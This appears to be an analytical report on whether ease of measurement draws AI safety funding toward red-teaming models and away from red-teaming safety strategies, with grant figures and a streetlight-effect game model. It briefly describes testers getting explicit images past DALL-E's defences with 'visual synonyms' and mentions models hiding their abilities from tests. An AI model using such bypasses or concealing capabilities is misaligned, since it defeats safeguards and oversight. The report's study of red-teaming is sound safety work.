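# Does measurability bias AI safety funding toward red-teaming models over red-teaming strategies?

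## What are model red-teaming and strategy red-teaming, and why is only one easy to score?

Red-teaming means attacking something on its owner's behalf to find its weak points before an enemy or an accident exposes them. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, people use the word for two different jobs.

Model red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. It is one kind of evaluation, a category that also includes benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). Strategy red-teaming is adversarial criticism of a plan or policy, such as an AI company's safety policy or a proposal for how governments should control advanced AI. It targets the assumptions that must hold for the plan to work.

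Model tests usually produce a number, unlike most critiques of plans. Funders and AI companies may favour model tests for that reason, but whether this suspicion is fair depends partly on what makes work easy to score.

### One attack on a model, one attack on a plan

Suppose a company hires testers before releasing a chatbot because it worries that the chatbot will teach people to make a nerve agent. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs this kind of campaign. OpenAI picks testers to suit the risks it has in mind, decides which version of the model they get (with or without safeguards), gives them an interface and written instructions, and then sorts through their findings. Testers typically record the prompt, the model's reply, the category of harm and a risk rating, with notes on how they chose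 the rating.

The company can use records like these to compute an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that succeed under a stated counting rule. The choice of rule can change the rate a lot. Suppose the testers try 100 forbidden requests in ten wordings each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts work. The success rate is 3% per attempt, but if the 30 successes fell on 30 different requests, it is 30% per request.

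Suppose the same company has a safety plan that depends on the leading laboratories slowing down together once AI systems become dangerous enough. Another team gets the plan, but no model, and looks for the key assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were false. The plan assumes that the rivals would recognise the danger at about the same time, that each could check whether the others had really slowed, that competition law would let them agree to slow down, and that no government would order its own laboratory to carry on. The team then argues how each assumption could fail. For example, the laboratory in second place might treat the shared warning as its chance to overtake.

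At the end, the company gets a memo. It may be far more valuable than a log of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), or it may be worthless, and the company can't tell which by rereading it.

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) classifies red-teaming by what the team tests, and the nerve-agent team and the slowdown team fall into different categories.

| Type, in Janssen's scheme | What the team tests | Question it tries to answer | Who deals with the answer |
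|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Networks, applications, infrastructure | Can an attacker get through the technical defences? | IT security |
| AI red-teaming | A model's outputs, robustness and potential for misuse | Can someone induce unsafe output? | AI safety and technical teams |
| Governance red-teaming | Oversight, controls, lines of accountability | Does the oversight still function under attack? | Risk or board committee |
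| Strategic assumption stress-testing | The aims of a strategy and the assumptions under it | What must be true for the strategy to succeed, and how good is the evidence? | Board and executives |

Janssen's "AI red-teaming" is model red-teaming. Strategy red-teaming covers both governance red-teaming and the stress-testing of assumptions, since a laboratory's safety policy consists of controls and beliefs about why those controls will be enough. Janssen wrote the scheme for company boards deciding whether to adopt AI, and this report extends it to the safety plans of the companies that build AI. Janssen supplies a scale for grading the evidence and a protocol for validating the method, but acknowledges that the method has not been tested empirically across organisations.

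### How the word got from war games to chatbots

In the early 19th century, the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red for the enemy from Kriegsspiel to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran Cold War simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

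Intelligence agencies also developed a different practice, arguing against their own side's conclusions. After its analysts misread the build-up to the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Department of Defense formed red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers how to question a plan. The practice is much older than these institutions. The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming* mentions an ancient Persian custom of deliberating on an issue once drunk and once sober.

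Military writers disagree about which of these activities counts as red-teaming. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book of the same title, notes that Zenko includes simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis, while the usual definition covers only looking at a problem from the adversary's side. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a group that plays the adversary a "red cell" and defines a red team as a group that challenges an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* reports that a US joint doctrine note also requires such a team to be independent of the planners and the intelligence staff.

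The US National Security Agency had red teams attack classified systems in the 1980s, and AI developers later borrowed the term from cybersecurity. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into misbehaving. Soon afterwards the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, observed in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that the term was coming to mean little more than prompting. People can prompt a model without seeing its inner workings, and prompting attracts attention. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, a definition that does not cover plans.

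Majumdar and colleagues describe red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem. They think AI red-teaming lost something important when it narrowed to finding flaws in models that companies have already built. They would restore the missing part as "macro-level" red-teaming, which covers seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who is pushing the project and why, and what the owners must never allow the system to do. Model testing continues alongside this as "micro-level" red-teaming.

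This seems right as a description of how AI companies and officials use the word, but it simplifies the history. Red-teaming first meant playing the enemy and later came to include questioning the plan, so AI red-teaming stays fairly close to the earlier practice. Majumdar and colleagues also don't count exercises or money, and they don't attribute the narrowing to ease of scoring. Their macro level covers one AI product and its surroundings, which excludes a plan about how rival laboratories will behave, although the questions they would ask at inception could fairly easily be applied to such a plan.

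### What makes work easy to score

Measurability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can score a piece of work against an agreed outcome. It depends on four things: whether people agree on what counts as failure, how soon the result arrives, whether the test can be repeated, and whether anyone can retest a fix. The nerve-agent team's work is more measurable than the slowdown team's on all four, though sometimes by less than one would expect.

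The nerve-agent team takes its definition of failure from a threat model, which describes the system, its vulnerabilities and the situations in which they might cause harm. CSET, in a later survey of 23 red-teaming tools and resources, uses the analogy of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank has to decide whether it fears burglars with lockpicks or someone who talks an employee into opening the door, because the choice determines what the team tries and what a success would show.

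In practice, people agree less than this suggests about what counts as a failure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. They described replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, and answers to "how do you build a bomb?" that are inaccurate or plain fiction. A fictional recipe is a failure if engaging with the question counts, but not if only usable instructions count. Only three of the 22 came from industry, so the big laboratories may have firmer rules. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* draws on a workshop whose participants also said that red-teaming had no established best methods.

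Still, a model red team can write down a rule before it starts, and other people can apply the same rule. The slowdown team mostly can't. If it makes a good case that one rival would defect, the plan's supporters can reply that the plan never needed every rival to cooperate, or that a plan with a 40% chance of working beats the alternatives. Either reply might be correct, and then the team has found a real weakness in a plan that the company should keep anyway.

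The two teams differ most in how quickly their work can be scored. A model answers in seconds, and software can grade the answer almost as fast. One person whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Of the tools in CSET's survey that can run tests directly, more than half use another AI system as the judge. CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgements are, so some of this speed comes with an unknown loss of accuracy. The slowdown team can also work quickly. The Ministry of Defence estimates that its more deliberate techniques take several hours. But the slowdown team's work can't be scored until laboratories actually face the choice, which may take years. And if the company accepts the criticism and rewrites the plan, nobody will ever see how the original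 would have fared.

Model red-teaming results are less repeatable than outsiders tend to assume. The same attack can work on one try and fail on the next, or work on one model and not on another. But a team that runs an attack 200 times can report how often it works. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI also uses prompts from human testers as seeds for automated evaluations, which it can rerun quickly and cheaply, though they warn that findings go out of date as models change. For the slowdown plan, a company can ask a fresh team to review the same document and see whether the two teams raise the same objections. That would measure whether critics agree, but not whether rival laboratories will slow down, because the plan can't be tried repeatedly under the same conditions.

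A fix to a model is also easier to check than a fix to a strategy. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences with "visual synonyms", wordings for something that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release, and anyone with the list of prompts could check the result. AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). Even then, a retest can show that the flaw remains. If the slowdown team gets the company to add mutual inspections to its plan, the company can only check the change by asking the critics whether they think the plan has improved.

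These scores are meant to stand in for ground truth, an independent fact that settles whether a finding was right. Model red-teaming has less ground truth than its percentages suggest, and is easy to score only in comparison with strategy red-teaming. If a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, what matters is whether they work, and one interviewee remarked that a question about poison gas needs a professional to judge the answer. Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw their work as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, where success rate and coverage matter more than labels fixed in advance. Only two started from predefined labels of harm. Ji and Shea-Blymyer's *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* describes AI red-teaming as highly context-dependent and qualitative, with inconsistent reporting.

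### Tabletop exercises and safety cases

Tabletop exercises, in which people take roles and play through a scenario, fall between these two examples. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023), a UK government blog post, describes them as structured simulations with specific rules, data and methods, in which participants stress-test plans. CSET noted in 2023 that the chip maker NVIDIA includes tabletop exercises in its approach to AI red-teaming.

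The slowdown plan could be tested with a game. Five players each run a laboratory, a sixth plays a government, and on the third turn a warning arrives that the newest models are dangerous. The organiser counts how many laboratories keep training. The outcome is surprisingly easy to measure because failure is defined, the result is available the same day, other players can repeat the game, and the organiser can add an inspection rule and run it again. But the game lacks ground truth, since the players are not chief executives with investors and a lead to protect, and the count may not reflect what the industry would do. A funder who insists on numbers from strategy work can get them this way, but the game is probably more useful for revealing assumptions in the plan that nobody had noticed until a player exploited them.

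A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside review of a safety case combines testing and argument. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a nerve agent. The reviewer can rerun the tests, so this part of the review is about as easy to score as model red-teaming. The developer may also claim that staff will shut the model down when an alarm sounds, which a drill could partly check. And it may claim that its tests would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities. For that claim, the reviewer has to rely on argument, much like the slowdown team. The more a safety case rests on claims that someone can test today, the more its review resembles model red-teaming, and any score the review gets will mostly reflect those claims.

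### Two views of the imbalance

The streetlight effect, named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is there, is the habit of searching where information is available instead of where the answer is most likely to be. Economists have modelled it formally. The argument that this happens in red-teaming is that funders have to justify grants and laboratories have to justify staff, and they can do so every few months with a count of jailbreaks but not with a memo about rival laboratories. Money would then keep going to tests of models after it would do more good elsewhere, and the assumptions the whole plan depends on would go unexamined. For example, a plan that needs rivals to slow down will fail if they don't, even if the attack success rate is cut from 3% to 1%.

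The opposing low-return view is that red-teaming strategies achieves too little to justify much funding. Without ground truth, nobody can tell whether a critic of a strategy is good or merely confident. Critics don't find out when they were wrong, so they don't improve, and the owner of a plan can dismiss any objection. Model red teams find real flaws, and developers can fix at least some of them. On this view, a sensible funder would put most of the money into red-teaming models even if nobody cared about having impressive results to report.

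People seldom argue these views against each other in print. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues come close to making the streetlight argument when they write that current practice tends to reflect risks that are "easily measurable", that fit regulation or that have caused public controversy. But this remark comes from their review of earlier work, not their interviews, and it concerns which harms testers look for in models, so applying it to the neglect of plans is an inference. On the other side, Janssen concedes that strategic red-teaming is resource-intensive and would reserve it for major commitments, and the Ministry of Defence warns that formal red teams take time to set up and organisations often can't spare the resources. Neither concludes that criticism of plans has a low expected value.

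Both views can be partly true because they are mostly about different quantities. The low-return view is strongest as a claim about averages, since the typical unscored critique may well change nothing. Whether model red-teaming gets too much money depends on how much good the next dollar or hour does. Suppose a laboratory has fifty people attacking its models and nobody attacking its plan. Even if most critiques of plans are useless, the first critic might still be a better hire than the fifty-first tester, because nobody has raised the obvious objections yet. With fifty people on each side, the low-return view would look much stronger. Funders may also favour what they can count and still have ended up near a sensible division. The argument therefore depends on the actual budgets and on what an extra dollar would buy at their present size.

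## How unequal is the spending?

Public records show much more money going to tests of AI systems than to criticism of plans, but they can't be used to calculate a ratio of spending on the two kinds of red-teaming. Funders file their grants under headings such as evaluations, governance and field-building (training people and supporting the organisations they work in). Model red-teaming falls under evaluations, but strategy red-teaming could fall under governance, field-building or no heading.

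The number that looks most like evidence for the streetlight argument comes from 2024 and concerns Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

With about two months of 2024 left, an outside analyst spent a few hours reviewing Open Philanthropy's public grant database. It listed about $28 million for technical AI safety that year, of which about $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarking. Funding for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analyst worried that the field would learn a lot about when dangerous systems appear but do little to prevent them.

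The 68% depends on how the analyst sorted the grants. The analyst first separated out the policy grants, then gave each remaining grant a focus area, such as evaluations, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or field-building. They mostly went by the grant's name, looked further only occasionally, and warned that the results contained errors.

A grant to red-team a laboratory's safety policy or a proposal for governing AI would probably have been classed as policy in the first step, and the 68% excludes policy grants. The figure compares evaluations with other technical work, so it would be the same whether Open Philanthropy had spent nothing or $50 million on strategy red-teaming.

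Most of the $19 million came from one call for proposals on language model benchmarks, so it wasn't obviously for red-teaming either. A single call can greatly change how a funder's spending is divided in one year, so the 68% is weak evidence of a lasting preference. However, ease of scoring may have influenced the decision to run that call.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis but pointed out that the $28 million total was too low. The year wasn't over, and the website didn't yet list some approved grants, so the total wasn't comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023. The grantmaker also disputed the claim that evaluations lead to no action, arguing that their results can create the will to adopt safeguards.

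Open Philanthropy later put its technical safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million. Evaluations' true share was therefore between about 38% and 82%, depending on how much of the missing $22 million went to them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a larger 2024 total, $168 million, because it adds security and field-building to technical safety. The $19 million for evaluations is about 11% of that total, though late grants may have raised it.

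### Grants and events since 2005

Another analyst's 2026 history of AI safety lists 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026. It includes 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. Evaluations received about $96.7 million of that, nearly all in 2024 and 2025.

Four public bodies account for about $76 million of the evaluation money: the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the American one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the European Union's AI Office. For Canada and Australia, the compiler entered the whole announced budgets, which cover five and four years respectively. Canada's $36.5 million is therefore about $7 million a year, and it has to pay for everything the institute does.

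The dataset also leaves a good deal of testing out of its evaluation total. It lists only $1.5 million of evaluation grants from Open Philanthropy, far below the roughly $19 million the earlier analyst found for 2024 alone. The compiler classed the British government's £100 million AI taskforce, which became the UK AI Security Institute, as field-building. Moving that item (about $125 million) to evaluations would more than double the evaluation total, to about $222 million.

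The compiler tracked research papers about red-teaming but did not itemise any funding for it. Some of the grants listed under evaluations pay for red-teaming, so the lack of a separate figure does not mean that funders give it nothing.

Spending on strategy is even harder to measure. The written account of the dataset gives no grant total for "macrostrategy", the compiler's term for broad reasoning about global risks. Recorded governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. That gap is much smaller than one might expect, but governance includes legal research, policy work and advocacy, and only an unknown share of the money goes to red-teaming strategies.

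The compiler's data include six "Foundations and strategy" events in 2005–2013 and about five in 2024–2026. Their share of all events fell from 67% to 6% because the total grew from nine to more than 80.

Even that may read too much into the counts, because they reflect what the compiler collected, and the compiler searched recent years in much more detail. The category is also a poor match for strategy red-teaming. It includes forecasting and the mathematical theory of idealised agents, but excludes governance, which made up 26 of the 82 non-grant events in the last period. At least one loss was real, since the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the earliest strategy institute in the dataset, closed in 2024.

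### What funders gave in 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown quickly since then. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient Giving's spending largely sets the pattern for private money. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of the main funders gave in 2025. The estimates total roughly $550 million, including about $400 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million, because the Bulletin counts a slightly different set of grants. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives through another.

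Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a split between evaluations and strategy in its announcement, but it does describe some very large grants:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy
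- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and will expand its benchmarks, its data and its work on the economics of AI

Only part of Epoch's work is clearly evaluation, and none of the three organisations exists mainly to criticise plans. The largest grant went to research whose success is hard to measure, which suggests that the funder doesn't pay only for what it can measure. It remains unclear whether strategy red-teaming gets enough funding.

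Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, also listed "strategic analysis" among the things it would fund. Someone who wanted to red-team a governance plan could have applied, although an invitation is much weaker evidence of spending than a grant.

Governments have put their money mostly into institutes that test models. The British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports the same sum in the Budget, along with £40 million for a new unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Neither article gives the period the £120 million covers.

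DSIT, the government department responsible for the AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models and has over 100 technical staff. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its budget can't all count as testing. Some of the money also goes to outside projects. The institute's *Grants* page lists grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as misuse and cyberattacks, and describes 20 other projects on risks to systems like hospitals, energy grids and financial markets.

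The AI Safety Fund is smaller and closer to model red-teaming. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropic partners, partly to pay for independent, standardised evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, seven test or benchmark AI systems or measure how much those systems help people, and none of the 11 appears to red-team a plan. One project, by the company Faculty AI, has red-teaming in its name and aims to automate attacks on models to test for biosecurity risks.

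*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)* reports 2025 commitments to a nonprofit that tests models, but the $30 million also supports other research and field-building. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants. Three of them, worth $763,000, support evaluations, including $500,000 for FAR.AI's tests of whether models will manipulate people. The other two, worth about $402,000, support AI governance. They pay for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and for groups that help about 130 organisations coordinate. Neither funds criticism of a plan, so the ratio of about two to one doesn't compare spending on red-teaming models with spending on red-teaming strategies.

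Commercial testers get money from investors and customers. Four AI security companies, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, have together raised about $219 million in disclosed equity. Investors expect a return, and the companies sell defences as well as tests. Large AI laboratories pay for their own red teams out of operating budgets, which grant databases don't cover. Including that spending would probably widen the gap in dollars, since laboratories need people and computing power to test each major release.

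Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, is the clearest recipient on the strategy side. It received $365,000 in the 2025 cycle of a programme described in *Where regrantors give* by Manifund, a platform that gives budgets to individual experts, known as regrantors, who decide where the money goes. That was about 18% of the cycle's roughly $2 million, the largest share of any recipient. Inspect Evals, a collection of model tests, got $50,000. The team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, got $15,000.

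These sums are contributions from one programme, and either organisation's full budget could be much larger. Forethought develops strategies as well as questioning them. A complete account of the strategy side would include both organisations' budgets, the costs of people who run tabletop exercises, and the money offered in prizes for criticism.

| Money | Side | Amount | What the figure includes |
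|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, evaluation grants | Testing | About $19 million, most of 2024 | Mainly benchmarks, classified largely by grant name; omits grants not yet published |
| Public bodies in Canada, Australia, the US and the EU | Testing | About $76 million, nearly all dated 2024–2025 | Whole multi-year budgets for the Canadian and Australian institutes |
| UK AI Security Institute (Professional Security) | Mostly testing | £120 million extra, Budget of October 2026 | Everything the institute does; number of years not given |
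| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Mostly testing | Over $5 million for 11 grants | Tests, monitors and detection tools; one project names red-teaming |
| FAR.AI (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*) | Mostly testing | Over $30 million committed in 2025 | The whole organisation, including field-building |
| Four AI security companies | Mostly testing | About $219 million in equity | Investment in products and defences as well as tests |
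| Founders Pledge, evaluation grants | Testing | $763,000, first half of 2026 | Manipulation tests and a common format for results |
| Founders Pledge, governance grants | Neither | About $402,000, first half of 2026 | Polling, media work and coordination |
| Forethought (Manifund) | Strategy | $365,000, 2025 cycle | Regrants from one programme, for strategy research in general |
| *AI 2027* team (Manifund) | Strategy | $15,000, 2025 cycle | Regrants from one programme, for forecasting and policy research |
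| Coefficient Giving | Mixed | $351 million in 2025 | Technical safety, security and field-building, with no split |

These figures can't give a like-for-like ratio, because one side is a fund or an institute and the other is a few donations to one research group. The regrants to Forethought are about one-fourteenth of the AI Safety Fund's $5 million and about one four-hundredth of the British government's £120 million.

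Manifund's Trace is a bigger database, covering about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants, but it doesn't solve the problem. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, that they may be wrong, and that some of the totals are guesses. Somebody would have to read each grant description to decide which grants pay for red-teaming models and which for red-teaming strategies. Even then, an organisation that does both would have to say how it divides its general support between them.

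It still seems very likely that funders spend more on model red-teaming than on strategy red-teaming, though the size of the gap is unknown. Several institutions exist mainly to test models, and some have budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. Much less identifiable money goes to strategy, and only some of it pays for criticism.

### Why a gap is not yet a bias

The gap is the difference in spending between red-teaming models and red-teaming strategies. Bias here means the part of that gap that exists because one kind of work is easier to score, after allowing for what each kind costs and how much good it does. A large gap can therefore involve no bias if differences in cost and benefit explain all of it.

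Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $400,000 in specialists and computing, and a three-person critique of the developer's safety policy costs $25,000. A funder who commissions one of each spends 16 times as much on the model, even if it has no preference for testing models. To spend equally on both, the funder would have to buy 16 critiques of the same policy, and the later ones would mostly repeat the earlier ones.

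In a briefing reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the AI Security Institute cautioned that cheap evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Criticising a plan takes time and expertise but usually little computing power, so comparing spending can exaggerate the difference in effort. Comparing staff numbers would remove some of this distortion, but would require a count of people who criticise plans to set beside the institute's 100-odd technical staff.

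Legal deadlines also create demand for tests. Founders Pledge explains that the EU AI Office was due on 2 August 2026 to gain powers to enforce rules on the most advanced models, but lacked the capacity to test for manipulation. The funder paid outside groups to help the office prepare, which is reasonable even for someone who doesn't care about measurable results. A defender of the streetlight argument could answer that lawmakers rely on tests partly because tests produce clear results, so the bias would enter through the law before any funder made a decision. It isn't possible to tell from the grants alone whether that happened.

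Funders also have too few people to assess proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars depend on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient Giving likewise says staff time is its main constraint. By the Bulletin's figures, Coefficient's 70 AI safety staff would have to move about $14 million each in 2026. A grantmaker under that pressure has good reason to prefer one $10 million grant to a hundred small ones, and strategy red-teaming projects tend to be small. This would put them at a disadvantage whether or not their results can be measured. The staff shortage and measurability may be hard to separate as causes in practice, since a proposal with a clear measure of success is probably quicker to assess.

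Doubt about whether a policy would help can also limit governance funding. Open Philanthropy wrote in an older account, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, that it was often unsure whether achieving a particular governance goal would be good or bad in the long run, and that this could be enough to make the goal a low priority. Such doubt explains caution about promoting a plan better than caution about criticising one. Open Philanthropy responded partly by funding research into which goals would have good effects, through grants to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Some of that research may amount to strategy red-teaming, even if it isn't called that.

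Much criticism of plans never appears in any grant database. The 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's grants, for example, took a few hours, challenged how the funder divided its money, and drew a detailed reply from one of its grantmakers. It would probably count as zero dollars of spending on strategy red-teaming. Coefficient Giving also has an internal team, led by Claire Zabel, that works on what the funder should do if AI transforms society within a few years. The cost of any criticism of the funder's plans by that team is part of the payroll. The same is true when a lab employee argues against the lab's safety policy in a meeting.

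Some model red-teaming is also unpaid, such as the work of volunteers who attacked chatbots at DEF CON. The gap in hours could therefore be narrower or wider than the gap in dollars.

A better test for bias would compare proposals that grantmakers considered equally valuable, where only one promised a countable result. Rejection rates alone could mislead. For example, the AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, but it had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. People who red-team strategies had little reason to apply, so any bias would be in the choice of topics and wouldn't show up among the rejected applications.

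Manifund's regrantors come closer to a useful comparison because they choose freely and publish their reasons. Two of them funded Forethought without needing a score. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 and pointed to its high-level strategic thinking, and Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and said its work had strongly influenced his own safety research. But they may have been deliberately filling gaps left by larger funders, and the whole programme distributed about $2 million in a cycle when Coefficient Giving was committing hundreds of millions.

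## Why might ease of measurement draw too much money to model red-teaming?

Grant records can't show whether ease of scoring caused any of the gap in spending, so the case for bias depends on finding a way it could happen and checking whether AI safety funding works that way. Economists have modelled two possibilities. A fairly good option that everyone can see may stop people from looking for a better one, and rewarding countable work may pull effort away from other work. People in AI safety have added guesses about what funders want and which researchers last in the field. None of these arguments is about red-teaming, and applying them to it takes extra assumptions, some of which look doubtful.

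### How a fairly good option can stop the search

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, turned the joke about the drunk and the lamp into a game. Several players choose among the same projects, each with a low, medium or high payoff. They know how common each payoff is, but not which project has which. In the first period they choose in turn, and they can see which projects earlier players chose but not the payoffs. Then everyone learns the payoff of every project that somebody tried. In the second period they choose again and can switch to the best project anyone found. Players who pick the same project each get its full payoff, and a player's score is the total for the two periods.

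Suppose there are five players and five projects, and each project pays 0 with probability 0.6, 3 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. An untried project is worth 1.9 on average (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10). At the start all five look the same, so the players lose nothing by spreading out, and they try all five. The chance that at least one project pays 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the chance that the best one pays 3 is about 51%. The second period is worth about 0.41 × 10 + 0.51 × 3 = 5.6 to each player, so each expects about 1.9 + 5.6 = 7.5 in total.

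Now suppose the players learn before they start that one particular project is worth 3. A player who tries an unknown project first gives up 1.1 on average (3 − 1.9) for a 10% chance of gaining 7 more in the second period, which is worth only 0.7. All five players therefore choose the known project twice. They end up with 6 each instead of 7.5, and nobody finds a project worth 10.

| What players know at the start | What they do | Expected total per player | Chance that the group finds a 10 |
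|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try all five projects | 7.5 | 41% |
| One project pays 0 | Try the other four | 6.9 | 34% |
| One project pays 3 | All take the 3 twice | 6.0 | 0% |
| One project pays 10 | All take the 10 twice | 20.0 | 100% |

Players do better after hearing that one project is worthless than after hearing that one is fairly good. The first player to explore would give up 1.1 but raise the second-period payoff of all five players by 0.7 each, or 3.5 in total. Exploring would help the group but leave the explorer worse off, so even players who reason well wait for someone else to do it.

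The result holds only if the medium payoff is between 2.5 and about 4.3. Players would explore anyway if it were lower, and if it were higher, taking it twice would beat what they could expect from starting with no information.

Whether the trap exists also depends on how rare the best projects are. With the chance of a 3 held at 30%, exploring isn't worth it even for the group if fewer than about 5% of projects are 10s. If more than about 12% are 10s, individual players will explore without encouragement. The trap exists only between those two figures, where the group would gain from exploring but no single player would.

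We can state the disagreement about red-teaming in these terms by treating model red-teaming as the known 3 and each untried way of criticising plans as an unknown project. The low-return view is that very valuable critiques are so rare that funders are right not to fund the unknown projects, while the streetlight argument is that such critiques are somewhat more common than that. The exact percentages come from made-up payoffs, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

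### Diamonds and disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online with 180 people in December 2024. Groups of five chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. When the experimenters revealed a ruby at the start, the group's earnings fell by about 5%, and the group was 56% less likely to find a diamond in rounds that had one. (The results table gives the second figure as 56 percentage points, which would be a larger relative fall.) Groups also explored far fewer unknown mountains. Revealing a topaz made no detectable difference.

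The gap between 5% and 56% matters because a group that settles for rubies earns almost as much as before, so its members would have little reason to suspect they had missed anything. A funder that checks whether its grants are doing reasonably well could be in the same position.

The economists then looked for the pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists concentrated on that lead and didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome had attracted a similar number of publications, but its early leads were weak, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

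Across thousands of diseases, those with a medium-value lead before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The regression on the full sample gives a smaller difference than this headline figure, about 11 points.

Diseases with a promising early lead may differ from the others in ways that also affect later discoveries. To deal with this, the economists relied on human genes that scientists can study cheaply because mice have them too. Whether those genes are moderately important for a given disease is close to chance. This method gives a much larger estimate, 60 points, but its comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already found a high-value gene, so it supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The study is also a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed.

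Competition weakens the effect. In a version of the experiment where only the first three players to choose a mountain got paid, revealing a ruby no longer lowered earnings, and it reduced diamond discoveries by less than half as much. When only the first player got paid, revealing a ruby no longer affected discoveries. Among the diseases with the most researchers, a medium-value lead made no significant difference to later breakthroughs.

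### Are AI safety funders playing this game?

Model red-teaming is a reasonable match for the ruby because funders know roughly what they will get from it, but the rest of the game is less like AI safety funding.

In the game, players fail to explore because most of the benefit goes to others. A funder who controlled two of the five moves would explore alone, because it would give up 1.1 and gain 0.7 on each of its two moves in the next period. Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of private AI safety money. If red-teaming strategies turned out to be valuable, it would get most of the benefit of finding that out, so free-riding doesn't explain its choices well. Free-riding is a better explanation for small funders, governments, and perhaps laboratories, each of which could wait for a rival to work out how to red-team a safety policy and then copy the method.

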